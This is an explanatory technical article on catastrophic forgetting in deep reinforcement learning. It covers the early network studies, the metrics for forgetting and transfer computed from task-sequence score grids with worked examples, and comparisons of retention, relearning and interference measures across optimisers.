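# Catastrophic forgetting in deep reinforcement learning: how it is measured and how it differs from supervised learning

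## Reinforcement learning, supervised learning and the first reports of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of what a neural network has already learned when it is trained on something new. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training changes in small steps until the outputs are good. Psychologists drew attention to the problem around 1990, using small networks that learned from examples with known answers. It also occurs in deep reinforcement learning, where a network controls an agent that learns by trial and error. An agent that has mastered one video game and then trains on a second will often play the first one badly afterwards. Much of the explanation is the same in both cases, but a reinforcement learner gathers its own data and partly constructs its own learning targets, which makes it harder to tell how much it has forgotten and why.

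### Agents, returns and values

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment one step at a time. The state is a full description of the environment at a given moment, an action is a move open to the agent, and the reward is a number that the agent receives after each move. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. (Strictly speaking, many agents observe only part of the state, but most papers write "state" anyway.)

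In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor with two squares, A and B, and an exit beyond B. It can step forward or back. Stepping forward from B takes it through the exit, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives no reward, and stepping back from A leaves the agent in A.

The agent aims for a high return, which is the total reward it collects. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, distinguishes a plain sum over a fixed number of steps from a discounted sum, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight out earns a discounted return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it starts in A and 10 if it starts in B.

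The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows a particular policy from there on. For the policy "always step forward", V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10. For a policy that steps back one time in five, the same squares have values of about 8.3 and 9.5. The correct values depend on the policy as well as the environment, so they change when the policy changes. Many agents learn the action-value function Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knows Q can act by choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

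### Two update rules

Temporal-difference learning estimates values without waiting for the episode to end. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent applies

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a step size. The target, r + γV(s′), is the reward just received plus the agent's own discounted estimate for the next state.

Suppose both estimates in the corridor start at 0, α is 0.5 and the agent always walks forward. On the first pass, the target for A is 0.9 × 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0, while the target for B is 10, so its estimate rises to 5. The target for A is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on the second pass and 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 on the third. It rises because the estimate for B rises, even though the corridor and the agent's behaviour stay the same. Q-learning, the method behind many agents that play Atari games, applies the same idea to action values, replacing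 V(s′) with the highest Q in the next state.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, waits for the episode to finish and then, for each action taken, applies

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's weights and G for the return that followed the action. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) makes the action more likely. The update multiplies this gradient by G, so a higher return raises the action's probability more.

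In a simple example of this rule, the corridor agent has a single weight θ and steps forward with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts in B with θ = 0, so this probability is one half, and α is 0.1. If the agent steps forward, G is 10 and the gradient term is 0.5, so θ rises by 0.5 and the probability of stepping forward rises to 0.62. If it steps back first and then walks out, G is 8.1, and the update for that first step lowers θ by 0.405. The rule therefore reinforces the worse action too, though less strongly. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from G for this reason. With a baseline of 9, the forward step raises θ by 0.05, and the backward step, whose return is below the baseline, raises it by 0.045. The average change is 0.0475 with or without the baseline, but with it both updates raise θ, and learning is much less noisy.

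Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) builds on this rule with a clipped objective that limits potentially destabilising updates (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used mostly for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and weights each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It therefore needs no learned value function as a baseline.

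The two families also tend to differ in which data they can use. REINFORCE and PPO are on-policy, which means the agent collects experience with its current policy, updates the policy, and then discards the experience. It discards the experience because the update is an average over actions the current policy would take, and old data were collected by an older policy. Q-learning is off-policy. Its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually did, so a corridor agent can learn the value of walking straight out from episodes in which it moved back and forth. Off-policy agents therefore usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they draw random batches for training. In most implementations the buffer is a queue, and once it is full each new transition replaces the oldest.

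### What supervised learning holds fixed

In supervised learning, the learner trains on a dataset of inputs, each labelled with the right answer. Training shuffles the examples and goes through them many times, so each small batch is a random sample of the whole set. If an update on one example makes the learner's answer to another worse, the second example will appear again with the same label, and the learner can correct the error.

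At each step, a classifier trained in the usual way moves its weights along ∇ ln π(label|input), which is the REINFORCE update with the label in place of the sampled action and a constant 1 in place of the return. The classifier is given the correct label, whereas the corridor agent isn't told that forward is correct and has to try both actions and compare them. The agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so an agent that starts in B and has learned to leave at once will hardly ever visit A again. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the data distribution "shifts as both the policy and the environment evolve".

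Researchers often want to know how far training has moved a policy, in either kind of learning. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Suppose an old policy P steps forward or back with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and a new policy Q does so with probabilities (0.9, 0.1). Then KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, while KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If the new policy never steps back, KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite and KL(Q ‖ P) is only 0.69. A policy also has a separate distribution for every state, so any single figure is an average over a chosen set of states. Two policies that behave identically in B but quite differently in A have a measured divergence of zero if the researcher samples only B.

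### The first reports, 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen published the first of the two founding studies in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it had all of them right. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that involve a two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of work on the problem, that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos. They fell to 1% after ten trials and to zero by the fifteenth. Even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets, went wrong at the start of the second stage.

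Researchers expected some interference, since people show it too. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, its performance on the first list collapsed. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing weights, but none of these helped enough. The network learned both lists without difficulty when it was trained on them together.

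Ratciff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More learning also did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from unfamiliar ones, and sometimes reduced it. Both early studies used a strict criterion that counted an item as remembered only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its trained value. A network that scores zero on this test can no longer give the answer, but its weights may still hold traces of it.

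French attributes forgetting to the network storing all its knowledge in a single set of weights. A toy model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the mechanism. Suppose it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5, and is then trained to output 2 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects the new output, so training raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The model now outputs 2.5 for the old input. The weights (2, −1) fit both examples, and training on the two together would find them. Training on the second alone does not, because its loss does not include the error on the first.

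Had the new input been (1, −1), training would have moved the weights to (1.5, −0.5), and the old input would still have produced exactly 1, because the two inputs have no overlap (they are orthogonal). Much of the early work on remedies tried to reduce overlap inside the network by making different inputs activate different units. French's method boosted the most active hidden units and damped the rest. It reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn, but such sparse codes tended to generalise less well, because overlap also allows a network to apply what it learned from one input to another. A lookup table avoids forgetting by storing every answer separately, but for the same reason it cannot generalise.

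Overlap is not always harmful, though. French also describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. New examples from that domain then no longer caused catastrophic interference, presumably because they closely resembled what the network had already learned.

### Training on tasks in turn

A learner must be plastic enough to absorb new material and stable enough to keep the old, a difficulty known as the stability–plasticity trade-off. It applies to any learner that receives its material in sequence, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that larger modern networks still tend to forget catastrophically when they train on something new. Pan and colleagues add a third requirement, that the learner work with limited memory and computation. Without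 such a limit the problem would be trivial, since an agent could keep a separate network for every task.

In the standard experiment, researchers train one agent on a sequence of tasks, for a set number of steps each, usually without access to the earlier tasks. During training, they test it on the earlier tasks, and in many studies on the later ones too. Nolle and colleagues trained a simulated car on perpendicular parking, two kinds of diagonal parking and parallel parking, with 500,000 steps on each, and measured success on all four tasks throughout. When training switched from perpendicular to diagonal spaces, the PPO agent's success at perpendicular parking dropped sharply while its success at the new task rose. Before the switch, it had improved slightly at diagonal parking without practising it.

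A fall like this could have meant that the network was too small to hold all four skills. To check, they trained fresh agents on the four tasks mixed at random, for the same total number of steps. These agents reached success rates close to those of agents trained on a single task. The network was therefore large enough, and the order of training caused the forgetting, as it had with McCloskey and Cohen's word lists.

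French reports a parallel in rats that learned when to press a lever for food. Rats that learned a 40-second interval and then an 8-second one relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had first learned it, but rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them rapidly. French takes the first result as a sign that learning the 8-second interval had erased what the rats learned about the 40-second one, though he calls this only one reasonable interpretation.

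The protocol produces a grid of scores, one for each task at each stage of training, and the usual measures of forgetting all summarise that grid.

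## Calculating forgetting from scores on a task sequence

In this grid of scores, R(i, j) stands for the score on task j after training on task i. With three tasks, and success rates between 0 and 1 as the scores, the table might look like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

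The diagonal (0.90, 0.80, 0.70) contains the score on each task just after the agent finished training on it. Scores below the diagonal are for tasks the agent trained on earlier, and scores above it are for tasks it has not trained on yet. Some papers swap the two indices, so formulas that look different may be equivalent.

### Forgetting and backward transfer

Average final performance is the mean of the bottom row, here 1.40 / 3 = 0.467.

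Forgetting on task j is R(j, j) − R(N, j), where N is the number of tasks. The agent in the example forgets 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 on task 1 and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on task 2, an average of 0.50. Forgetting on task 3 is zero by definition because no training follows it (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022, *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*). Pan and colleagues leave the last task out of the average for this reason. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, includes it. Doing the same in the example would reduce the average by a third, to 1.00 / 3 = 0.33, compared with a reduction of only 5% over the benchmark's 20 tasks.

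Backward transfer is the same difference with the sign reversed, R(N, j) − R(j, j), averaged over the earlier tasks. A positive value means that later training improved performance on the old tasks. In the example it is −0.50. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) introduced the score in work on image classifiers. Robotics papers, such as *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), often report "negative backward transfer" instead. This is the same as forgetting, so it is 0.50 in the example, and lower values are better.

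Pan and colleagues also set any negative forgetting to zero before averaging, so gains on some old tasks don't offset losses on others. If an agent loses 0.20 on one old task and gains 0.20 on another, its average forgetting is 0.10 with this rule and 0 without it. An agent that scores above zero under this rule may therefore still be better at its old tasks overall.

Other studies compare the final score with the best one the agent reached on the task at any earlier stage. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

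max R(t, j) − R(N, j), with t running from j to N − 1

The example still gives 0.50, because both old tasks had their best scores on the diagonal. If training on task 2 had raised the score on task 1 from 0.90 to 0.95, forgetting on task 1 would be 0.75 measured from the best score and 0.70 measured from the diagonal. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) notes that forgetting from the best score is always at least as large as backward transfer with its sign reversed, because the best score is at least as high as the one on the diagonal. The difference between the two measures is whatever the agent gained on old tasks after moving on and then lost again.

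### Forward transfer

Researchers use the term "forward transfer" for several quantities, and the same agent can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Wołczyk and colleagues measure how fast the agent learns. They average its success rate over the whole training period on task i, which is the area under its learning curve (AUC), and compare this with the area for an agent that learns the task from scratch:

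FT = (AUC − AUC of the single-task agent) / (1 − AUC of the single-task agent)

If the single-task agent averages 0.50 over the period and the agent with earlier training averages 0.60, forward transfer is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. The denominator is the largest possible gain, 1 minus the single-task average, so the same gain of 0.10 over a single-task average of 0.80 gives 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. The score can't exceed 1 but has no fixed lower limit. An agent that averages 0.10 where the single-task agent averages 0.80 scores −3.5, and a few such tasks can dominate an average across tasks. If the single-task agent succeeds throughout, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, so Wołczyk and colleagues avoided trivially easy tasks.

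Forward transfer can also be measured from the score before training, which takes less computation because that score is already in the table. For task j, the measure is R(j − 1, j) minus the score of an untrained agent on the same task. If an untrained agent in the example succeeds 5% of the time on both later tasks, the differences are 0.05 and 0, and forward transfer is their average, 0.025. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), a suite of benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, uses this version because training a separate agent on every task would roughly double the computation. This version is not very informative when the network has separate output units for each task, because the units for a new task are still untrained when the agent is tested on it. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* describes this problem in classifiers that are given new classes, and it would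 also affect the agents of Wołczyk and colleagues, which have a separate output layer for each task.

Another version of forward transfer compares scores after training. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a robotics study, subtracts the score of a single-task model from R(j, j). If single-task agents in the example reached 0.85 on task 2 and 0.75 on task 3, this forward transfer would be −0.05. The earlier training would then have given the agent a slight head start but left it with slightly lower scores after training than the single-task agents. Its forward transfer by area could be positive or negative, depending on how quickly it learned in between. In work on image classifiers, *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines a related term, intransigence, as a model's inability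 to update its knowledge.

### CORA's pairwise table

An average doesn't identify which later task did the damage. Powers and colleagues therefore calculate a forgetting score for each pair of tasks, with i as the old task and j as the one the agent has since trained on:

F(i, j) = 10 × (best earlier return on i − return on i after training on j) / |largest return seen on i|

The "best earlier return" is the highest return measured at the end of any previous training period. F is averaged over several runs and multiplied by 10, only to make the table easier to read. A positive entry means the agent got worse at task i.

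For the example table, F(1, 2) = 10 × (0.90 − 0.40) / 0.90 = 5.6, F(1, 3) = 10 × (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.90 = 7.8 and F(2, 3) = 10 × (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 3.8. The formula measures from the best earlier score, so F(1, 3) includes the 5.6 lost during training on task 2. Training on task 3 added only 2.2 to the forgetting of task 1, and summing the entries for task 1 would count the 5.6 twice.

*Don't Forget the Critic* (Poole, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the measure to compare the return just before training on task j with the return just after it. Losses are negative in this version, so the entries for task 1 are −5.6 for the loss caused by training on task 2 and −2.2 for the loss caused by training on task 3. Together they make up the total loss of 7.8.

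Both studies train on sequences that repeat. On the second pass, each task comes after all the others, so the table has entries for every pair of different tasks. Powers and colleagues average each entry over the passes. Poole and colleagues no longer separate forward from backward transfer, because the distinction is no longer clear.

### Reading forgetting alongside final performance

A weaker agent might reach only 0.30 on each task and end with scores of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.30. It forgets 0.05 on task 1 and 0.02 on task 2, an average of 0.035, compared with 0.50 for the agent in the table. But its average final performance is only 0.277, compared with 0.467. The agent in the table forgets about 14 times as much but still performs better when training ends, because its scores were much higher before they fell.

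With forgetting averaged over all N tasks, a simple identity links the figures:

average score just after training = average final performance + average forgetting

For the agent in the table, this is 0.467 + 0.333 = 0.80, the mean of the diagonal. For the weak agent, it is 0.277 + 0.023 = 0.30. A reader can therefore work out how much an agent initially learned even when a paper doesn't report it.

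This matters for the results that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on three random sequences of ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the collection that also supplies Continual World's tasks, with a million steps on each task and ten runs per method. Reset trains a new network for each task, and Finetune keeps training the same one. Average uses temporal-difference targets averaged over all past tasks. PackNet reserves part of the network for each task. The first two columns of figures below are from the paper, and the other two are calculated from the identity.

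| Method | Final performance | Forgetting | Score just after training | Share of that score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.093 | 0.710 | 0.803 | 88% |
| Finetune | 0.037 | 0.427 | 0.464 | 92% |
| Average | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 84% |
| PackNet | 0.491 | 0.000 | 0.491 | 0% |

Average forgot little because it had learned little. Its forgetting score is about a tenth of Reset's and almost as low as PackNet's, but it succeeded in only about 8% of attempts even on tasks it had just practised, and it later lost most of that ability. Finetune also forgot less than Reset and had learned less. These three methods lost nearly the same share of what they had learned, though the share for Average is rough because it divides one small, noisy number by another. PackNet is the only one of the four that kept its skills, though Reset learned each task considerably better when training on it.

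The results of Wołczyk and colleagues on 20 tasks follow the same pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning had forgetting of 0.73 and final performance of 0.05. An agent called Perfect Memory, which keeps all its past experience for training, had forgetting of only 0.07 and final performance of 0.12. Adding the two figures gives the average score just after training on each task, which was about 0.78 for fine-tuning but only 0.19 for Perfect Memory, so Perfect Memory had little performance to lose. Its forward transfer was also worse, at −1.34 compared with 0.20 for fine-tuning.

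An agent that learns nothing has a perfect forgetting score of zero. When Kessler and colleagues trained Impala, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method, to find a goal in three small grid worlds, its final performance and its forgetting were both 0.00. With ten times as much training, its final performance rose to 0.16 and its forgetting to 0.06.

The formulas for final performance and forgetting both contain the final score, so Kessler and colleagues expect the two measures to move in opposite directions. If an agent happens to do well in its last evaluation, its performance rises and its forgetting falls by the same amount. A method that does better on both has therefore not necessarily passed two independent tests. The average score just after training is a useful third measure because it excludes the final evaluation.

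### Methods that score zero by construction

PackNet's 0.000 follows from its design. After training on a task, it prunes the less important weights, freezes the rest and lets later tasks use only the pruned ones. It also stores a mask for each task that records which weights to switch on. When the agent returns to an old task, the mask restores exactly the network it had before, so R(N, j) must equal R(j, j), apart from evaluation noise.

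A forgetting score of zero may require only a saved copy of the network from the end of each task. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) compares two agents trained in the same way, by fine-tuning one network on each task in turn. FT-1 is tested on every task with the final network, while FT-N is tested on each task with the copy saved at the end of that task. Their forward transfer is identical, but final performance is 0.44 for FT-1 and 0.99 for FT-N on ten versions of the Atari game Space Invaders, and 0.15 and 0.81 on seven versions of Freeway. Because the training is the same, this difference comes entirely from the saved copies.

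Malagón and colleagues leave forgetting out of their main table because it affects only FT-1 and the baseline that starts afresh on every task. Their own method, CompoNet, can't forget because it adds a new module for each task and freezes the old ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* also reports no forgetting in supervised learning when each of 20 tasks has a separate classifier. Accuracy on the first task stays at 0.4180 at every later stage, and backward transfer is 0.0000.

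Freezing can still be a good solution, depending on how much the agent learns and what the method requires. PackNet had zero forgetting in three studies that used different sequences or versions of Meta-World tasks, but its final performance was 0.80 in the study by Wołczyk and colleagues, 0.49 in Sun and colleagues' and 0.24 in Malagón and colleagues'. PackNet also requires the identity of the current task to pick the right mask, and the total number of tasks in advance to divide up the network.

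A near-zero forgetting score is more informative when the method could have forgotten. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises, but does not prevent, changes to the weights it estimates are important for earlier tasks, so later training can still overwrite them. Wołczyk and colleagues measured forgetting of 0.02 for EWC, with final performance of 0.60. This is evidence that the penalty worked on those tasks, though forward transfer of −0.17 suggests that it also slowed new learning.

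### Putting returns on a common scale

Success rates suit these formulas because they run from 0 to 1 on every task. Returns have no common scale, and often nobody knows the highest possible return.

Suppose an agent's return falls from 400 to 200 in one game and from 20,000 to 15,000 in another, and that random play scores 0 in both. The average drop is 2,600 points, and 96% of it comes from the high-scoring game. If we instead divide each drop by the return just after training, the low-scoring game has the greater loss, 50% compared with 25%, and the average loss is 37.5%.

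The result depends on the divisor. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) measures rewards relative to those of an expert trained on each task alone. If experts reach 1,000 in the first game and 20,000 in the second, the agent's losses are 20% and 25% of expert level, so forgetting is again worse in the high-scoring game. Dividing by the agent's own earlier return gives the share of its skill that it lost, while dividing by the expert's return gives the loss relative to good play.

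The measured loss also depends on which score counts as zero. If random play scored 150 in the first game, the agent would have been 250 points above random before the fall and 50 points above it afterwards. It would have lost 80% of its improvement over random play, although its return fell by half.

CORA's formula divides by the largest return seen, without subtracting the return of random play. This works poorly when the largest return is close to zero. In a game where returns range from −20 to 20 and the agent's best is 1, a fall to −9 covers a quarter of the range but produces a forgetting score of 10 × 10 / 1 = 100. Powers and colleagues caution that the forgetting and transfer scores are less meaningful when returns are low, as they were on their household-robot tasks. On one sequence of these tasks, where no agent generalised to the test conditions, the replay-based agent CLEAR has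 a forward-transfer score of −8.0.

The units can change even within one paper. Sun and colleagues report Reset's forgetting as 0.710 on the robot tasks and 1.31 on a set of simplified Atari games. The robot figure is a difference between success rates, but for the games they divided by each task's standard deviation, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

Another approach replaces the return with a bounded measure. Malagón and colleagues count a game as solved if the return passes a threshold chosen for that game. With thresholds of 300 and 10,000 in the example above, the first game goes from solved to unsolved, while the second stays solved and its loss of 5,000 points doesn't appear in the results. The robotics study of vision-language-action models instead gives partial credit for each completed step of a task, because a success-or-failure score can't distinguish a robot that nearly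 finished from one that never started.

*Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning* (2020) uses a score built by hand for a simulated hopping robot, where perfect behaviour scores 1. The reason is that no agent can have the ideal height and speed at every moment, so there is no attainable best return to divide by, but its average height and speed can be ideal. The score is

1 − 0.8 × (height − 1.3)² / 1.3² − 0.2 × |speed − target speed| / 4

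A score like this also depends on its weights. If the target speed is 2, a robot that stands still at the ideal height scores 0.90, so an agent could completely forget how to hop forward and lose only a tenth of its score.

Forgetting can also be measured without returns. Sun and colleagues define it as the distance between the old policy and the new one, for example their KL divergence, averaged over the states that the old policy visited. They use the old policy's states because the new policy may no longer visit the ones that mattered in the old task. They also offer a version based on Q-values, but prefer the policy version because Q-values have the same problem of scale as returns. However, the distance between policies can be large even when performance hasn't dropped. If two routes to a goal are equally good, an agent that switches from one to the other changes its policy a lot but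 gets the same return.

### Noisy evaluations and collapse within a task

Each score in the table is an estimate from a limited number of episodes. Powers and colleagues run ten episodes per task at each evaluation. If an agent's true success rate is 0.80, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.13. Forgetting is the difference between two such measurements, so its standard error is about 0.18. An agent that has lost nothing may easily appear to have forgotten or gained 0.20 on a single task.

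These errors cancel out over many tasks and runs in the signed measure, but not in a measure that sets negative forgetting to zero. If an agent's true success rate stays at 0.80 and each evaluation has ten episodes, forgetting under that measure averages about 0.07. Comparing with the best earlier score produces a larger bias. The best of five evaluations of this agent averages about 0.93, so its apparent forgetting is about 0.13. The bias grows with the number of evaluations, so a study that tests its agents more often will find more forgetting unless it also runs more episodes per evaluation or smooths the scores.

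Powers and colleagues smooth their scores with a moving average. On one of their game sequences, the average covers 20 evaluations spaced 250,000 steps apart, or 5 million steps in all, which is also how long the agent trains on each game before moving on. The smoothed score at the end of a game therefore includes evaluations from when the agent had barely started to learn it. Smoothing makes the score steadier but tends to understate how good the agent had become, and so how much it later forgot.

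Results also differ between training runs, often by more than the evaluation error. Wołczyk and colleagues typically used 20 runs per method because reinforcement learning tends to be less stable than supervised learning. Kessler and colleagues also used 20 runs. Their DreamerV2 agent's forgetting on the grid worlds averaged −0.11, which suggests a slight improvement on old tasks, but it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

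Forgetting scores can also mislead when performance collapses before a task ends, which can happen in reinforcement learning even while the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent reaches 0.90 halfway through task 1, falls to 0.50 by the time training switches to task 2, and finishes the sequence at 0.45. The usual formula gives forgetting of 0.05. The best-score formula also gives 0.05 if the table has only one row per task, because the table then omits the peak of 0.90. With scores from throughout training, the best-score formula gives 0.45, but 0.40 of that was lost before the agent had seen any other task. The full learning curve is needed to separate the collapse from the effect of later training.

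Losses can also go unnoticed if the agent recovers from them before the new task ends. Poole and colleagues add a measure they call Worst Transfer, which compares the return just before a new task with the lowest return at any point during it. For example, success on an old task might fall from 0.90 to 0.10 midway through the new task and return to 0.85 by the end. When both measures are divided by the largest score, the change from start to finish is −0.06, while Worst Transfer is −0.89. However, because Worst Transfer uses the lowest of many noisy scores, it will usually be negative even for an agent whose ability never changed.

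## How forgetting differs from interference, slow relearning and loss of plasticity

When an agent's score on an old task falls, its weights may have lost the skill, or they may still hold it in a form that a little practice would restore. The forgetting score can be the same in both cases, so researchers also measure how quickly an agent relearns a task, how much different inputs activate the same hidden units, and how a single update changes the network's other predictions. Whether a network can still learn at all after long training is a separate question.

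### Four measures

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compare four measures: retention, relearning, activation overlap and pairwise interference.

Retention is the performance left on an old task after training on a new one. In the simplest version, the learner masters task 1, then masters task 2, and is then tested on task 1 again. This last score is R(2, 1) in the grid of scores. Forgetting is R(1, 1), the score on task 1 before training on task 2, minus R(2, 1).

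Relearning adds another stage, in which the learner trains on task 1 again until it regains mastery. The score is the number of steps in the first stage divided by the number in this last one, so if mastery took 100 steps the first time and 50 the second, the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means that the second attempt was slower. Psychologists call a faster second attempt "savings", and Hermann Ebbinghaus used it to measure human memory in the nineteenth century. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to McCloskey and Cohen's experiments in 1989 and found the forgetting less severe than it had appeared from the test scores. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that some studies compare a learner with its own earlier progress, while others compare it with a model that has never seen the material.

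Activation overlap measures how far two inputs, a and b, activate the same hidden units:

s(a, b) = (1/n) Σ gᵢ(a) gᵢ(b)

Here n is the number of hidden units and gᵢ(a) is the activation of unit i when the input is a. French proposed the original version in 1991 because he thought overlap caused forgetting.

Pairwise interference is the change in the error on a after one update on b:

PI(a, b) = error on a after the update − error on a before it

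A positive value means that learning from b made the network worse at a. A negative value means that it helped.

The model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how the last two measures differ. Both weights are 0.5, so the model outputs 1 for a = (1, 1), which is correct. One small update towards an output of 2 for b = (1, 0) raises w₁ to 0.65 and the output for a to 1.15. The squared error on a rises from 0 to 0.0225, so the pairwise interference is 0.0225. If the correct output for a had been 3, the same update would have reduced the squared error from 4 to 3.42, giving interference of −0.58. The model has no hidden units, so overlap is computed here on the inputs, and it is (1 × 1 + 1 × 0)/2 = 0.5 in both cases. Overlap indicates that an update on one input will affect the output for the other, but not whether the error will rise or fall.

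Retention and relearning require a definition of mastery and at least two tasks, so they only measure forgetting between tasks. Activation overlap and pairwise interference require neither, so researchers can calculate them at every step of training on a single task. Researchers usually average these measures over many pairs of examples, and can also pair examples from different tasks.

Interference is the effect of a single update, whereas forgetting is what remains after many updates, some of which may repair the damage done by others. Interference also needn't reduce the return. Suppose going left is worth 8 and going right is worth 5, and an update for a different state lowers the agent's estimate for left from 8 to 6. The estimate is now wrong, but the agent still goes left, and its return falls only if the estimate drops below 5. For this reason, *Measuring and Mitigating Interference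 in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures interference in value estimates. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting itself as a loss of information, which can happen without any immediate change in performance.

### The 2021 optimiser study

Ashley and colleagues used the four measures to test whether forgetting depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its current gradient. SGD with momentum also carries over part of the previous changes. RMSProp divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, and Adam combines momentum with this scaling.

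Two of the tests used images: handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST. In the digit test, the network saw only ones and twos in phases 1 and 3, and only threes and fours in phases 2 and 4. It received no information about which phase it was in, so it could answer with any of the four digits. It learned from one new image at a time and moved to the next phase once its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps in a row. The clothes test had the same format.

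The other two tests came from reinforcement learning. In Mountain Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, and in Acrobot, a double pendulum swings itself upwards. The agent followed a fixed policy instead of learning to act, while a network learned the value of each state, which in these environments depends on how many steps remain in the episode. Each test had a single phase and no obvious standard of mastery, so Ashley and colleagues could measure only activation overlap and pairwise interference. They tuned each optimiser's step size for good learning performance, then ran each experiment 500 times.

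On MNIST, RMSProp retained the most, followed by SGD, but SGD had the best relearning score. The table shows the average number of steps to mastery in phases 1 and 3, and the ratios calculated from those averages.

| Optimiser | MNIST, phase 1 | MNIST, phase 3 | Ratio | Fashion MNIST, phase 1 | Fashion MNIST, phase 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 106 | 52 | 2.03 | 58 | 76 | 0.77 |
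| SGD with momentum | 136 | 155 | 0.88 | 107 | 205 | 0.52 |
| RMSProp | 60 | 49 | 1.22 | 36 | 81 | 0.45 |
| Adam | 83 | 136 | 0.61 | 60 | 153 | 0.39 |

SGD leads on MNIST because it learned slowly the first time. It halved its learning time in phase 3, but RMSProp still needed slightly fewer steps. SGD is therefore ahead of RMSProp only when each optimiser's relearning time is compared with its own first attempt.

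On Fashion MNIST, retention was below 0.001 with every optimiser, too low to use for ranking them. The relearning ratios could be used instead, and all were below 1, which means that training on the second pair of classes had left the network less able to learn the first pair than it was with its original random weights. This may be because phase 2 was long, at 375 to 816 steps, and the network spent all of it learning never to predict the first two classes.

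Activation overlap agreed poorly with the other measures. RMSProp had the second-highest overlap on MNIST but retained the most, so overlap alone can't explain forgetting. Pairwise interference agreed better. It was lowest for SGD, somewhat higher for RMSProp, and much higher for Adam and SGD with momentum. In Mountain Car, however, SGD showed the most interference of the optimisers, and Adam was one of the two with the least.

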